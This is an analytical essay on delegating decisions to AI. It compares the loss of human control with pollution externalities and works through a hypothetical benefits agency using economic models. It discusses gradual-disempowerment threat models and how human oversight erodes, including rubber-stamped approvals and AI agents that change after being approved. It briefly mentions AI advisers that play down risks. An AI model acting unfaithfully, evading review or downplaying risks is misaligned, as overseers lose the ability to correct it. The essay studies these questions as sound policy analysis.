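# Delegation to AI when the benefit and the loss of human control are the same act

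## Externalities, warming and the handing over of decisions to AI

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system a task or decision that people used to handle. For example, a bank lets a model accept or refuse the loan applications that its staff used to read, or a public office lets a system decide who receives a benefit. The organisation gains because people no longer have to do the work. Apparently for the same reason, human control shrinks, meaning that people are less able to decide outcomes, overrule decisions or take the work back.

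Governments have long experience with activities that do good and harm at once, much of it from regulating pollution. Emissions taxes, emission standards and tradable permits all assume that a factory can keep making its goods while polluting less. A similar assumption may not hold for delegation to AI. If the benefit and the loss of control are a single act, a regulator can do little except choose how much delegation to allow. If they can be separated, even partly, the regulator can require a smaller loss of control while preserving most of the benefit. Warming is the obvious comparison because people have spent decades trying to get energy without the harm, and the results can be measured.

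### Pigou's chimney

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the textbook example in 1920, a factory with a smoky chimney. *In the Shadow of Commodification*, by the political scientist Alyssa Battistoni, repeats his list of what the smoke cost the neighbours: damaged buildings and vegetables, extra washing and cleaning, and extra artificial light. None of these costs appeared in the factory's accounts, so the owner had no reason to consider them.

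Pigou's remedy, now called a Pigouvian tax, was to charge for an activity an amount equal to the harm that one more unit of it does to others. Suppose a tonne of soot does $30 of harm and the government charges a factory $30 a tonne. The owner can filter out the first tonne for $5, a second for $15 and a third for $40. The owner will filter two tonnes and pay the tax on the third, because filtering it would cost more than the harm it does. The owner will also stop making some goods that were barely worth making, because their cost now includes the soot.

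So the tax works by two routes. One is less production. The other is abatement, which means reducing a harm while keeping the activity that causes it, and where filters are cheap it does most of the work. A harm is separable when abatement can reduce it without an equal loss of the benefit. (Economists also speak of "additive separability", a narrower technical property: one party's output shifts another's total cost but not its marginal cost.)

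Ronald Coase attacked Pigou's scheme in 1960. He pointed out that smoke hurts people only if they live near the chimney, so both parties cause the damage, and the sensible aim is whatever amount of smoke makes the total value of production largest. He proposed turning the right to pollute into something people could buy and sell. The carbon tax comes from Pigou's idea and the carbon market from Coase's. Both put the price on the smoke and leave the factory free to find a cleaner way of making the same goods.

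### Energy with less warming

A line of arithmetic shows why a price on emissions need not be a price on energy:

emissions = activity × emissions per unit of activity

If only the first factor can change, cutting emissions means using less. If the second can fall on its own, the harm can be separated from the benefit. For electricity, the second factor varies widely, even though every kilowatt-hour can boil the same amount of water. According to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026), generating a kilowatt-hour in 2025 emitted about 170 grams of carbon dioxide in the European Union and about 695 grams in India.

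The most careful long-run evidence comes from factories. Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, found that air pollution from American manufacturing fell by 60 percent between 1990 and 2008 while output rose substantially. Pollution could fall because factories made less, switched to cleaner products (furniture instead of steel, say), or made the same products with less pollution. To tell these apart, Shapiro and Walker matched the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of emissions to census records of individual plants, and calculated emissions per dollar of output in 1990 for products in 1,440 narrow categories. They used these figures to estimate what later emissions would have been if every product had stayed as dirty as it was in 1990.

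Their results for 2008, with 1990 set at 100, were these:

| | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides | Coarser particles (PM10) | Fine particles (PM2.5) | Sulphur dioxide | Volatile organic compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If only total output had changed | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| If output and the mix of products had changed | 124 | 130 | 119 | 118 | 99 | 142 |
| What happened | 34 | 49 | 22 | 24 | 35 | 31 |

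Nearly all of the difference is between the second row and the third. Sulphur dioxide is a partial exception, since a shift towards cleaner products cancelled the growth in output, but its emissions fell by about two thirds more for other reasons. When Shapiro and Walker restricted the calculation to plants that make a single product, the middle row moved to between 89 and 119, and cleaner production of the same goods still explained most of the fall. *A Direct Estimate of the Technique Effect*, Levinson's separate study of the same period, reports that output rose by 35 percent while local air pollutants fell by 52 to 69 percent.

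Factories might have become cleaner because they became more efficient, or because trade moved business to better plants. To find the cause, Shapiro and Walker built a model in which each firm divides its labour between making goods and abating pollution, and pays a tax on every tonne it emits. American firms faced hundreds of overlapping rules and no single tax of this kind, so the economists calculated the tax that would have led firms to abate and emit as they did. This implied tax more than doubled over the period, and its rise accounts for most of the fall in pollution. Productivity and trade made little difference.

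The model also gives an idea of how much output a firm must give up to separate the harm from the benefit. If a firm spends a share ξ of its labour on abatement, its emissions per unit of output are proportional to (1 − ξ) raised to the power (1/α − 1), where α measures how hard it is to clean up the industry. Shapiro and Walker put the average α at 0.011, which means a firm can halve its emissions per unit by giving up a little under 1 percent of what the same labour could have produced. In basic metals, the hardest sector on their list, α is about 0.056 and the firm gives up about 4 percent. They assumed this formula to make the model tractable, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, the order of magnitude fairly illustrates a separable harm, since a firm can remove half the damage by giving up at most a few percent of the benefit.

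All of this concerns local air pollutants. The law did not limit carbon dioxide from factories in those years, and Shapiro and Walker found that the implied price of emitting it hardly changed.

The better evidence on carbon is recent and comes from power stations. In 2025 world demand for electricity grew by 849 terawatt-hours, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), an annual survey by an energy think tank. Low-carbon generation grew by 887 terawatt-hours, and generation from fossil fuels fell by 0.2 percent. That fall is notable for its cause, not its size. *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* (Lempriere, 2026), citing Ember, reports that earlier falls followed shocks such as the financial crisis and the pandemic, whereas this one came from a structural shift to clean power. The IEA puts the world average at 435 grams of carbon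 dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down about 3 percent in a year, with total emissions from electricity flat. It forecasts that up to 2030 demand will grow by 3.6 percent a year while emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by 3.7 percent, which would keep total emissions roughly flat.

Outside the power sector, emissions have separated less from economic growth. Carbon dioxide emissions from all energy use rose by about 145 million tonnes in 2025, to a record of nearly 38.4 billion tonnes, according to the IEA. The world economy grew by about 3.1 percent that year, so emissions per dollar fell even as the total rose. A separable harm can fall without the benefit falling too, but it won't necessarily fall, and in American manufacturing it took laws to reduce it.

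### Is "externality" the right word?

Some scholars think that economists should never have described warming as an externality. Battistoni finds the frame far too small because it treats what political leaders routinely call an existential threat as a technical error in prices. Battistoni also argues that prices are missing for ecosystem services, unpaid housework and even the cooperation of paid workers, so they are not a rare fault in an otherwise sound system. On this view, pollution is surplus matter that production creates alongside goods, and class power determines who has to live with it.

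If Battistoni is right, the term "externality" cannot distinguish warming from delegation to AI. When an office hands its decisions to an AI, it keeps the savings, but part of the loss of human control falls on the people it decides about. Like soot, that loss is an unpriced harm to outsiders.

The point about by-products also makes the two cases more alike. A coal furnace produces heat and carbon dioxide in one combustion, so there too the benefit and the harm are a single act. A filter or another source of heat could separate them. Therefore, even when a particular handover saves effort and removes control in one act, one still has to ask what else could have done the job.

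The legal scholar Madison Condon, in *Is Climate Change an Externality?*, objects to the label more directly. Condon argues that calling a harm an externality invites people to ask what level of it is efficient, when the right aim might be to eliminate it. Eliminating pollution and protecting health were stated goals of the American clean air and clean water laws of the early 1970s, and Congress expressly rejected economic analysis in designing the air rules. Condon prefers a phrase from Ilmi Granoff, who calls climate change "a substitution problem, not an externalities problem". On that view, the task is to replace fossil infrastructure, through public investment and industrial policy as much as through a tax. Condon considers the disagreement with Battistoni over the word abstract, since both want democratic control over what corporations invest in.

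A solar panel can supply the same electricity as a coal plant without burning coal. A similar substitute for delegation to AI would have to spare people the effort of deciding while still leaving the decisions to them, which sounds like a contradiction. That apparent contradiction accounts for much of the appeal of the claim that the benefit of delegation is inseparable from the loss of control.

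One of Condon's own examples suggests that a benefit and a harm can look inseparable only until someone invents a way to separate them. Before carmakers had the catalytic converter, the cost of cleaning up exhaust looked high enough to bankrupt the industry. Afterwards the cost was manageable, and in Condon's telling the industry invented the device only because the law threatened to shut the industry down. An observer in 1969 could have said in good faith that driving and producing smog were the same act, but this was true only of the engineering of the time. Anyone who says the same about delegating to AI and losing control needs to explain why a later invention won't separate the two.

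### How small handovers might add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known argument that losing control of a decision matters even if the machine decides well. Its hypothesis is that many small handovers to AI could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if machines never rebel or suddenly become more capable.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people act deliberately to influence them, by voting, choosing what to buy, boycotting and striking. It is also because these systems have needed human labour and thought to run, and so have had to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people matters more than deliberate action, and that its importance is hard to appreciate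 because nobody has ever seen it taken away.

Each handover to AI takes away a little human control. As a system depends less on people, their deliberate influence over it also weakens. A strike, for example, puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the workers. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, capable AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. The systems also affect each other. A company that has grown rich by automating can spend its money on changing the law and public opinion, making further automation easier. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

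The argument about the state starts from its dependence on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments widened schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, motivated armies and clerks. Human officials also apply the law, and they can use discretion, have to answer questions and can refuse an order. But governments have ordinary reasons to replace them, since officials work limited hours and make uneven decisions, and machines may cost less over time. The result could look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections would continue, but citizens would have less and less effect on what the state does, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

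Competition can keep people handing over decisions even when they notice that they are losing control, because a firm or country that insists on strict human oversight falls behind one that does not. Another obstacle is that a remedy in one place can do damage elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and shares out the money, it protects citizens' incomes but makes them dependent on a state that no longer relies on them.

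The closest thing to evidence that states serve people because they need them comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need little tax from their citizens. These states tend to be less answerable to their citizens, but this supports the argument only where a state depends on people for money. No state has yet stopped needing human officials, so the argument about dependence on their work rests on reasoning alone.

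Later work describes this idea in terms of formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and real authority, effective influence over what is decided, whoever holds that right. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes politicians who still sign the laws but rely on AI systems to tell them what to pass, how to word it and what the law already is. This separation of formal from real authority is also the central worry about delegation in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Each transfer may be reasonable, yet together they may weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise goals, until people have only formal authority. The analysis calls the loss "permanent" only when people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. This condition is useful to regulators because it gives them reason to check, at every handover, whether people could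 take the function back.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) proposes a causal chain in which institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and costly, so they delegate more to AI. People then lose the ability to do the work through lack of practice, which is called deskilling, and can no longer contest what the machine does or reverse the change. The chain is plausible, but it is a sketch of a world in about 2049, and each link would need its own evidence.

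### A missing mechanism

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers gradual scenarios as a group "insufficiently sociologically specified". Jedlička's main objection is that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* all make the loss of human influence worse, and none would slow it. History suggests that people would resist more than the scenario assumes. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers recently struck for rules on the use of AI. The professionals whom AI threatens now may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička adds that uniform worldwide disempowerment is unlikely because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

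This objection weakens the forecast because organised opposition, which the forecast leaves out, is one of the main responses when technology threatens people's livelihoods. Kulveit and colleagues pass over open conflict quickly, assuming that an AI-equipped security force could contain it. But Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Strikes work because someone needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will organise while they still have leverage. Lock-in, one of Jedlička's own mechanisms, also supports the forecast, since sunk costs and settled routines make a handover harder to undo whether or not people come to regret it.

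Researchers who take gradual disempowerment seriously also find the concept loosely defined. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control may go undetected until people have already ceded authority, and it calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within the narrow field of military AI. It also still lists as needed three pieces of work that Kulveit and colleagues had asked for: distinguishing AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, finding the thresholds past which influence collapses, and measuring whether any remedy works. Without this work, nobody can tell a regulator which handover of decisions to AI would go too far.

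None of these criticisms applies to an individual handover. When an office lets a machine make a decision, humans make one fewer decision, whether or not such handovers add up to a catastrophe.

### One act or two

The claim to test is that with AI the handover is both the benefit and the loss. An officer's time is free because the officer no longer decides the case, and the officer no longer deciding the case is the loss of control. The arithmetic of emissions has a counterpart:

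loss of control = decisions delegated × loss of control per delegated decision

With warming, engineers work on lowering the second factor, the harm per unit of activity. According to the inseparability claim, this factor is fixed for delegation. To lower it, a person would have to take back some of the deciding, and so spend the effort that the handover was supposed to save. Abatement would then mean delegating less, so a tax on delegation could work only by reducing the amount of it.

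This is a stronger reason than the one a carmaker could have given in 1969, because it rests on what delegation is, not on what current machines can do. In principle, a single arrangement that kept most of the saving while giving up clearly less than a matching share of control would refute it. Human control has several parts. Someone who hands over a decision no longer makes it, but does not necessarily lose the power to overrule the machine or to take the work back later.

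### The claims agency

A hypothetical public agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year. Currently, an officer reads each file, applies the rules, and grants or refuses the benefit. The agency could instead delegate any claim to an AI system, which would read the file and issue the decision without an officer looking at it.

Some claims take more officer time than others, so delegating them saves the agency more. After the cost of running the system, the savings are spread evenly from $0 to $100 per claim. The average is $50, so delegating all 100,000 claims saves $5 million a year. These figures are hypothetical and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

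Because the savings are spread evenly, delegating only the 50,000 claims that save the most would capture three quarters of the total. Those claims save $50 to $100 each, or $75 on average, for a total of $3.75 million. Delegating the other 50,000 would save another $1.25 million, and the last few claims would save almost nothing.

The director keeps the formal authority to grant or refuse every claim, whatever the agency delegates, but real authority over a delegated claim moves to the system unless somebody has the time, skill and information to overrule it. The $5 million does not include the harm to claimants whom the system wrongly refuses, or to citizens who wanted an official to be answerable for the refusal. Officers who stop reading files may also eventually forget how to judge them.

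## Finding out which losses are part of delegation and which only follow from it

Anyone judging a handover can begin by listing what people would lose. At the claims agency, officers would no longer decide the delegated claims, and claimants would no longer get their first answer from a person. Officers might lose the skill of judging files, and those who still check the system might stop paying attention. The director might find it harder to take the work back. The state would also need its officials a little less.

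Some of these losses may be inseparable from delegation, while others may not be. If a loss consists in handing over control, no safeguard can remove it without undoing the handover. If the handover only causes the loss, a safeguard might prevent it, as a filter keeps a furnace's smoke out of the air.

### One act under several descriptions

Philosophers of action have tried to say when two things are the same act. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagines a man pumping water into a house. He moves his arm, works the pump, refills the water supply and, because the water contains poison, poisons the people who live there. Anscombe asks whether he performs as many actions as there are true descriptions of what he does. In Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), someone flips a switch, turns on the light, lights up the room and unknowingly warns a prowler that somebody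 is home. Davidson counts this as one act with four descriptions.

The seminar handout *Act individuation and basic acts* contrasts Alvin Goldman, who counts flipping the switch and turning on the light as two acts, with Anscombe and Davidson, who count them as one. In *Anomalousness*, Jennifer Hornsby restates Davidson's point in terms closer to ordinary speech, saying that a person can do two different things even though doing one is the same event as doing the other.

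By switching the system on, the agency's director saves the officers time and also stops them from deciding those claims. On Davidson's account, these are all one act, which seems to be what the inseparability claim requires.

But calling the benefit and the loss "the same act" proves very little. A householder who turns on the light also warns a prowler in the same act, yet drawn curtains would have prevented the warning. The act counts as warning the prowler only because of what it happened to lead to. Burning coal also counts as warming the planet because of what it leads to, so the phrase "the same act" cannot show that delegation differs from burning coal.

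A loss is inseparable from delegation if nobody could hand over the decision without it. The test is to try to describe a handover without the loss. If the description contradicts itself, the loss is part of the handover. If the description is consistent but the situation would be unusual or expensive, the handover causes the loss. The test gives the same answer whether one counts acts as Davidson does or as Goldman does.

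Timing can help distinguish losses that are part of delegation from those that only follow from it. Anscombe raises a difficulty about when the man at the pump does the poisoning, since he may have stopped pumping before anyone drinks. An officer stops deciding claims on the day the system takes over, but the officer's skill fades over months or years, during which someone could intervene.

The descriptions also matter for blame. Notre Dame's teaching page *Anscombe's Intention* explains that a person may intend to throw a baseball without intending to break a window, so we ask whether they knew, or should have known, that "breaking a window" would also describe what they did. A director who meant only to save time can say that nobody foresaw the loss of skill, but that excuse is weaker if a regulator required a list of likely losses before the handover.

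### Sorting the agency's losses

Here is the test applied to the agency:

| What people lose | Could the handover happen without this loss? | How the loss arises |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' making of the delegated decisions | No | It is part of the handover |
| Officers' skill in judging files | Yes, if they keep practising | The handover causes it |
| The attention of those who check the system | Yes, if they have reason and time to look | The handover causes it |
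| The director's ability to take the work back | Yes, if the agency keeps enough capable staff | The handover causes it |
| The state's need for its officials | Yes, in the case of any one handover | Many handovers together produce it |

The answer in the top row is true by definition. If an officer still makes a decision, the agency hasn't delegated it or saved the officer's time, so the inseparability claim is correct here. The claim is also correct for a claimant who wants a human to make the first decision, because an appeal to an officer would only provide a human decision later.

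But delegating a decision doesn't by definition remove the other parts of human control, which are the abilities to overrule the decision and to take the function back. Anyone who argues from "the officer no longer decides" to "people have lost control" is assuming that these two abilities are also lost, without showing that their loss is part of the handover.

Those two abilities can still disappear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists what reviewers need before their approval protects anyone: adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse or stop an action. An officer could lose any one of these and keep the others. Lack of practice would erode competence, and a long queue would leave too little time for each case. According to the same paper, letting a system act directly, instead of only recommending, removes the chance to review an action before it happens.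 The agency's handover removes that chance by design, but it doesn't require giving up the chance to review a refusal afterwards.

The loss of information is a borderline case. The agency saves money largely because nobody reads the files, so not knowing what is in a particular file is almost part of the handover. But people can still learn about delegated claims in other ways, such as reading a few of them or hearing from claimants, and how much that costs is a practical question.

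Unlike the other losses in the table, the one in the bottom row is not produced by any single handover. If the agency's officers went on strike today, no claims would be decided. If the agency had delegated half of the claims, a strike would stop only the other half. Either way, the state would still need teachers, judges, tax inspectors and soldiers. A regulator who examines one handover at a time could therefore approve every one and never see the loss that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

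Part of this loss occurs as soon as a tested system is ready to decide claims, because the officers then have less leverage even if they still decide every claim themselves. Limiting delegation would protect some of their influence, because switching to a machine takes time and the state would have little practice at it. But it would not restore the position they had when no machine could do the work.

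### What the right to overrule is worth

The value of the director's formal authority over delegated claims depends on how a right to decide turns into influence over what happens. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole give the standard account of this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They note that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that the executives often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose. At each level, one party has the right to decide and another has the information.

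In their model, a principal and an agent must choose one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates. The principal's favourite is worth *B* to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth *b* to the agent. If they carry out the agent's favourite, the principal gets α*B* on average. If they carry out the principal's favourite, the agent gets β*b*. α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the two parties' interests agree. Investigating gives the principal a probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and gives the agent a probability *e*. It also lowers the principal's payoff by *g*ₚ(*E*) and the agent's by *g*ₐ(*e*).

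If the principal keeps the right to overrule, the payoffs are:

principal: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*ₚ(*E*)

agent: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*ₐ(*e*)

An informed principal picks the project that is best for the principal. An uninformed one accepts whatever an informed agent proposes, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. In that case the agent has real authority without any formal authority. If the principal gives up the right to overrule, an informed agent always gets its way, and the payoffs become:

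principal: *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *g*ₚ(*E*)

agent: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*ₐ(*e*)

Suppose for the moment that both go on investigating as much as before. Subtracting one of the principal's payoffs from the other gives the price of losing the right to overrule:

*E* × *e* × (1 − α) × *B*

The right to overrule matters only when both parties know the facts and disagree. If *B* = $100, α = 0.8, *E* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.6, the principal gets $74 with the right and $68 without it, a difference of $6 before the cost of investigating.

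But effort does change, and Aghion and Tirole see this as the main reason to delegate. An agent that may be overruled gains (1 − *E*)*b* from each extra unit of *e*. An agent that can't be overruled gains (1 − β*E*)*b*, which is at least as much, so it investigates more. If the agent's chance of finding the answer rose from 0.6 to 0.8 in the example, and the principal's stayed at 0.5, the principal would be back at $74. In the full model the principal also investigates less, because its findings now matter less often, and so it loses some real authority in addition to the formal authority it gave up.

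Under this formula, if nobody at the agency knows anything about a claim, *E* is zero, and the director's right to overrule the system on that claim is worth nothing. A law under which the director "retains the final decision" does not change *E*. Losses that only follow from the handover, such as fading skill and attention, therefore determine how much the remaining formal authority is worth. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal should keep the decisions it already understands well. An agency that delegates those decisions for long enough may stop understanding them, and its choice to delegate them would then appear justified.

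Aghion and Tirole designed the model for unusual decisions, where nobody knows at first which option is best. Most benefit claims are routine, so the model fits them less well than it fits the difficult ones.

### Overload and haste carry over to AI, but effort does not

Aghion and Tirole find that overload is one of the conditions that shift real authority to the agent, even when the principal keeps the right to overrule. A superior with many subordinates finds it harder to look into any one of them, so he investigates each less and approves more bad projects. This doesn't depend on the subordinates being human. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the same limit, which management theorists call the span of control, as central to overseeing AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for replacing human approval with an automatic check in the company's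 programming tool. It reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests and that paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests mounted up.

The effect of urgency also carries over. Suppose a project earns money for a limited time, a superior has a 10 percent chance per hour of finding out whether a better one exists, and α is 0.8. An hour's delay forgoes 0.8 of what the best project would earn in an hour, but gives a 10 percent chance of earning an extra 0.2 of that amount in each remaining hour. Leaving interest aside, the delay is worthwhile only if more than 40 hours remain, because 0.1 × 0.2 × 40 = 0.8. With less time, the superior should approve the proposal unread. People who supervise an AI system are constantly in this position if it produces decisions in seconds for users who are waiting for an answer.

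Real authority can also shift to an AI system without anyone delegating a decision to it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI systems that advise managers, and argues that this can happen when a system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. An officer may choose between two draft decisions, but the system has already ruled out every other option. A regulator who counts only formal handovers would miss this loss of control.

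The benefit that Aghion and Tirole expected from delegation, a harder-working agent, does not carry over to AI. A person who expects a superior to overrule them may stop trying, but an AI system has no comparable reason to slacken. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) builds its version of the model on the assumption that an AI, once developed, has no significant effort costs.

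Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best to take on more subordinates than its managers can properly supervise, because an overloaded manager can credibly promise not to interfere, and the subordinates then work harder. This argument for overload doesn't apply to AI systems, because spreading supervisors thinly doesn't improve the machines' work, though it still saves the supervisors' time.

The problem of motivation moves to the human. Athey and colleagues consider an organisation with an AI, which finds the best project with probability *E*, and a human agent who can also investigate. The better the AI, the less often the human's findings matter, so the human may "fall asleep at the wheel". In the simplest case, a human under an AI's authority finds the answer with probability 1 − *E*. With *B* = $100 and α = 0.8, the human working alone always finds an answer and earns the organisation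 $80. Giving the final say to an AI that finds the best project half the time lowers the total to $70, because the human investigates half as much. The organisation gains from adding the AI only if it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time.

The same case shows that this loss of attention is a consequence of the handover rather than part of it. If the AI succeeds 90 percent of the time and β is 0.8, the human finds the answer 10 percent of the time when the AI has the final say and 28 percent when the human does, with the same machine. But the organisation earns about $91 when the AI has the final say and $87 when the human does, so it has a reason to accept the lower attention. A loss that is separable from delegation may therefore persist simply because the party who could reduce it would earn less by doing so.

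These figures come from a formula that Athey and colleagues chose for convenience. They also assume that the AI picks what the organisation wants whenever it finds the answer. The figures illustrate how attention can respond to the design of a job, but they don't measure how large that response is.

### When one handover changes the cost of another

So far each office has made its choice alone. When firms compete, what it costs one firm to keep people may depend on whether its rivals have kept theirs. *Externalities, Welfare, and the Theory of Games*, a 1962 article by Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston, analysed this kind of dependence. It used "separable" in the additive sense, which concerns how costs combine, not whether a filter exists.

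Suppose firm 2 harms firm 1, and their outputs are *q*₂ and *q*₁. In the separable case, firm 1's cost is a sum of two parts, one for each firm's output:

*C*₁ = *q*₁² + 3*q*₂

If firm 1 can sell its product at $10, it does best to make five units whatever firm 2 does. Each extra unit from firm 2 costs it $3, so a tax of $3 a unit on firm 2 seems right. In the non-separable case the two outputs multiply:

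*C*₁ = *q*₁² + *q*₁*q*₂

Firm 2's output now raises firm 1's cost of making each additional unit. If firm 2 makes two units, firm 1 does best to make four, and a small increase in firm 2's output harms firm 1 at a rate of $4 a unit. If firm 2 makes six, firm 1 does best to make two, and the rate is $2. The right tax depends on both firms' outputs, which in turn depend on the tax. If the firms also harm each other, neither can choose its best output without guessing what the other will do. Davis and Whinston argued that a per-unit tax might then fail because there might be no stable outcome to aim for, and that a regulator might have to learn about the managers' psychology and their taste for risk.

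Economists soon disputed this. According to Jetzer, in *On Internalizing Externalities*, Stanislaw Wellisz proved in 1964 that a determinate set of taxes and subsidies does exist for non-separable externalities. Davis and Whinston replied in 1966 that nobody had a general method for solving his equations. Jetzer thinks this does not answer the proof, which is logically fair. But a regulator has to set a specific tax rate, so a correct tax is of little use if nobody can calculate it.

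Jetzer's own criticism is that outputs can multiply without making anyone's decision uncertain. The example, borrowed from the economist James Meade, is a forester whose trees bring rain to a wheat farm. Write the farmer's payoff as

*u* = *r*(*s*₁) × [*a* × *t*(*s*₂) + *b*] + *c* × *t*(*s*₂)

where *s*₁ is what the farmer does and *s*₂ is what the forester does. As long as the bracket is positive, the farmer should simply make *r* as large as possible. The forester affects how much the farmer earns and has no effect on which choice is best. Jetzer assumes that *t* is always positive, which limits the proof to neighbours who help, and grants that Davis and Whinston's analysis is more general in this respect. (The algebra needs only a positive bracket, so it would also cover mild harm.)

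Montgomery, in *Separability, Externalities, and Competitive Equilibrium*, criticises the theory from the opposite direction, arguing that even the separable case is less simple than it looks because firms can close. In the separable example above, firm 1 earns $25 before the harm from firm 2, which is $3 for each unit firm 2 makes. Once firm 2 makes more than about eight units, the harm exceeds $25 and firm 1 shuts down. Additional output from firm 2 then harms nobody. There may therefore be two quite different arrangements, one with both firms and little smoke and another with only firm 2 and a lot of smoke, each of which looks best to a regulator who considers only small changes.

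Delegation can make a firm's best choice depend on what its rival does, in which case Jetzer's escape is unavailable and Davis and Whinston's worry applies. In a hypothetical market with two lenders, a lender whose rival keeps its loan officers earns $10 a loan by keeping its own and would earn $8 by delegating, because some customers prefer to deal with a person. Once the rival has delegated and cut its prices, the lender loses $5 a loan by keeping its officers and earns $2 by delegating. While both lenders keep their officers, no tax is needed to stop them from delegating. After both have delegated, it would take a charge on delegation of more than $7 a loan to make either of them go back alone.

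In other markets, delegating may be more profitable for a lender whatever its rivals do. A regulator can then predict that every lender will delegate, although the loss to everyone else remains. The claims agency faces less competitive pressure than a lender because claimants can't get the same benefits elsewhere, but a finance ministry could still compare the agency's costs with those of agencies that have already delegated.

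Montgomery's point about closure has a counterpart in delegation. As an agency delegates more claims, it loses people who can judge a file. Once the last of them has left, delegating the remaining claims does no further damage to that ability. A charge equal to the harm from delegating one more claim would then include nothing for this loss, even though the loss was complete.

None of this settles whether someone could delegate with less loss of control. For example, smoke is non-separable in Davis and Whinston's sense if it does more damage when the neighbours hang out more washing, but a filter still stops it.

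### Losing the decision and keeping the outcome

One objection to the whole list of losses is that people hand decisions to others all the time and are often better off. A shareholder makes almost none of a company's decisions and still receives the dividends. If an AI system serves people faithfully, it's unclear why they lose anything important by letting it decide.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, makes this objection. It argues that even if human labour became worthless, people would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. Competition would not force owners to give their capital away, because they could compete by letting the AI earn as much as possible without supervision. The notes add that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. Well-aligned AI, which reliably pursues what people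 want, might therefore increase their effective control over events, and refusing to hand over to it could be a grave mistake.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the objection is right that losing a decision does not always mean losing the outcome. A perfectly faithful agent has α = 1, so the loss from giving up the right to overrule, *E* × *e* × (1 − α) × *B*, is zero.

Even then, the formula may leave out a loss. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want AI agents to do for them, found that participants cared about taking part in some activities themselves, as well as about trust and money. Even a perfect travel agent takes the planning away from someone who enjoys it. This loss belongs in the top row of the table, because no improvement in the agent can remove it. It will be small for many tasks, such as reading routine claims, which few officers would miss.

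The more serious difficulty is knowing whether α is 1 and being able to act if it falls. Shareholders, as Aghion and Tirole note, keep formal authority over a few matters, including mergers, changes to the company's charter and the election of directors. Their dividends are reasonably safe because they can see the accounts and ultimately remove the people in charge.

Aghion and Tirole call such an arrangement contingent delegation: the agent acts without asking, and the principal can step in later, though doing so is burdensome, as when legislators impeach a president. The principal will step in only if the loss outweighs that burden, so the harder it is to take a function back, the more unfaithfulness the principal has to tolerate. If the claims agency has let its officers go, it must recruit and train new ones before it can drop a bad system, and until then it will tolerate faults that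 it would once have corrected in a week.

AI systems may be harder to check than directors. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an AI agent can keep learning after people give it authority, which may change its memory, its skills and when it chooses to intervene. The agent may therefore have changed since people approved it, and they see it only through the records of what it did. The paper proposes a mandate that fixes the agent's purpose, scope and duration and limits how it may adapt, along with a rule that authority may shrink but never grow when one agent passes work to another. Such a mandate would help only if somebody could detect a breach and act on it.

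Replacing an AI system can also be difficult. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) observes that standard theories of delegation assume the principal has more bargaining power, whereas public bodies often depend on outside vendors, standardised tools and existing infrastructure. An agency that finds a fault may have no other supplier and no staff to do the work by hand.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* responds to this by arguing that gradual problems give people time to notice and that truthful AI advisers could warn them. This assumes that people can check which advisers are truthful and will want to listen to them. The notes also sketch the best case for the opposite view, and there they describe a scenario in which people come to prefer systems that play down the risks and treat warnings as attacks on their status.

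It also matters whom the agent serves. The notes acknowledge that if wages disappeared, economic power would concentrate in the small fraction of people who own capital. The example of the shareholder is no reassurance to someone who owns no shares. At the claims agency, α measures how well the system's choices match what the director wants. If the director cared mainly about the budget, α could equal 1 while the system refused people who are legally entitled to a benefit. Those claimants would receive it only if someone willing to act for them could examine the refusal and reverse it. The agency can delegate the first decision and still keep the power to reverse it, but if it had no skilled officers left, nobody could use that power.

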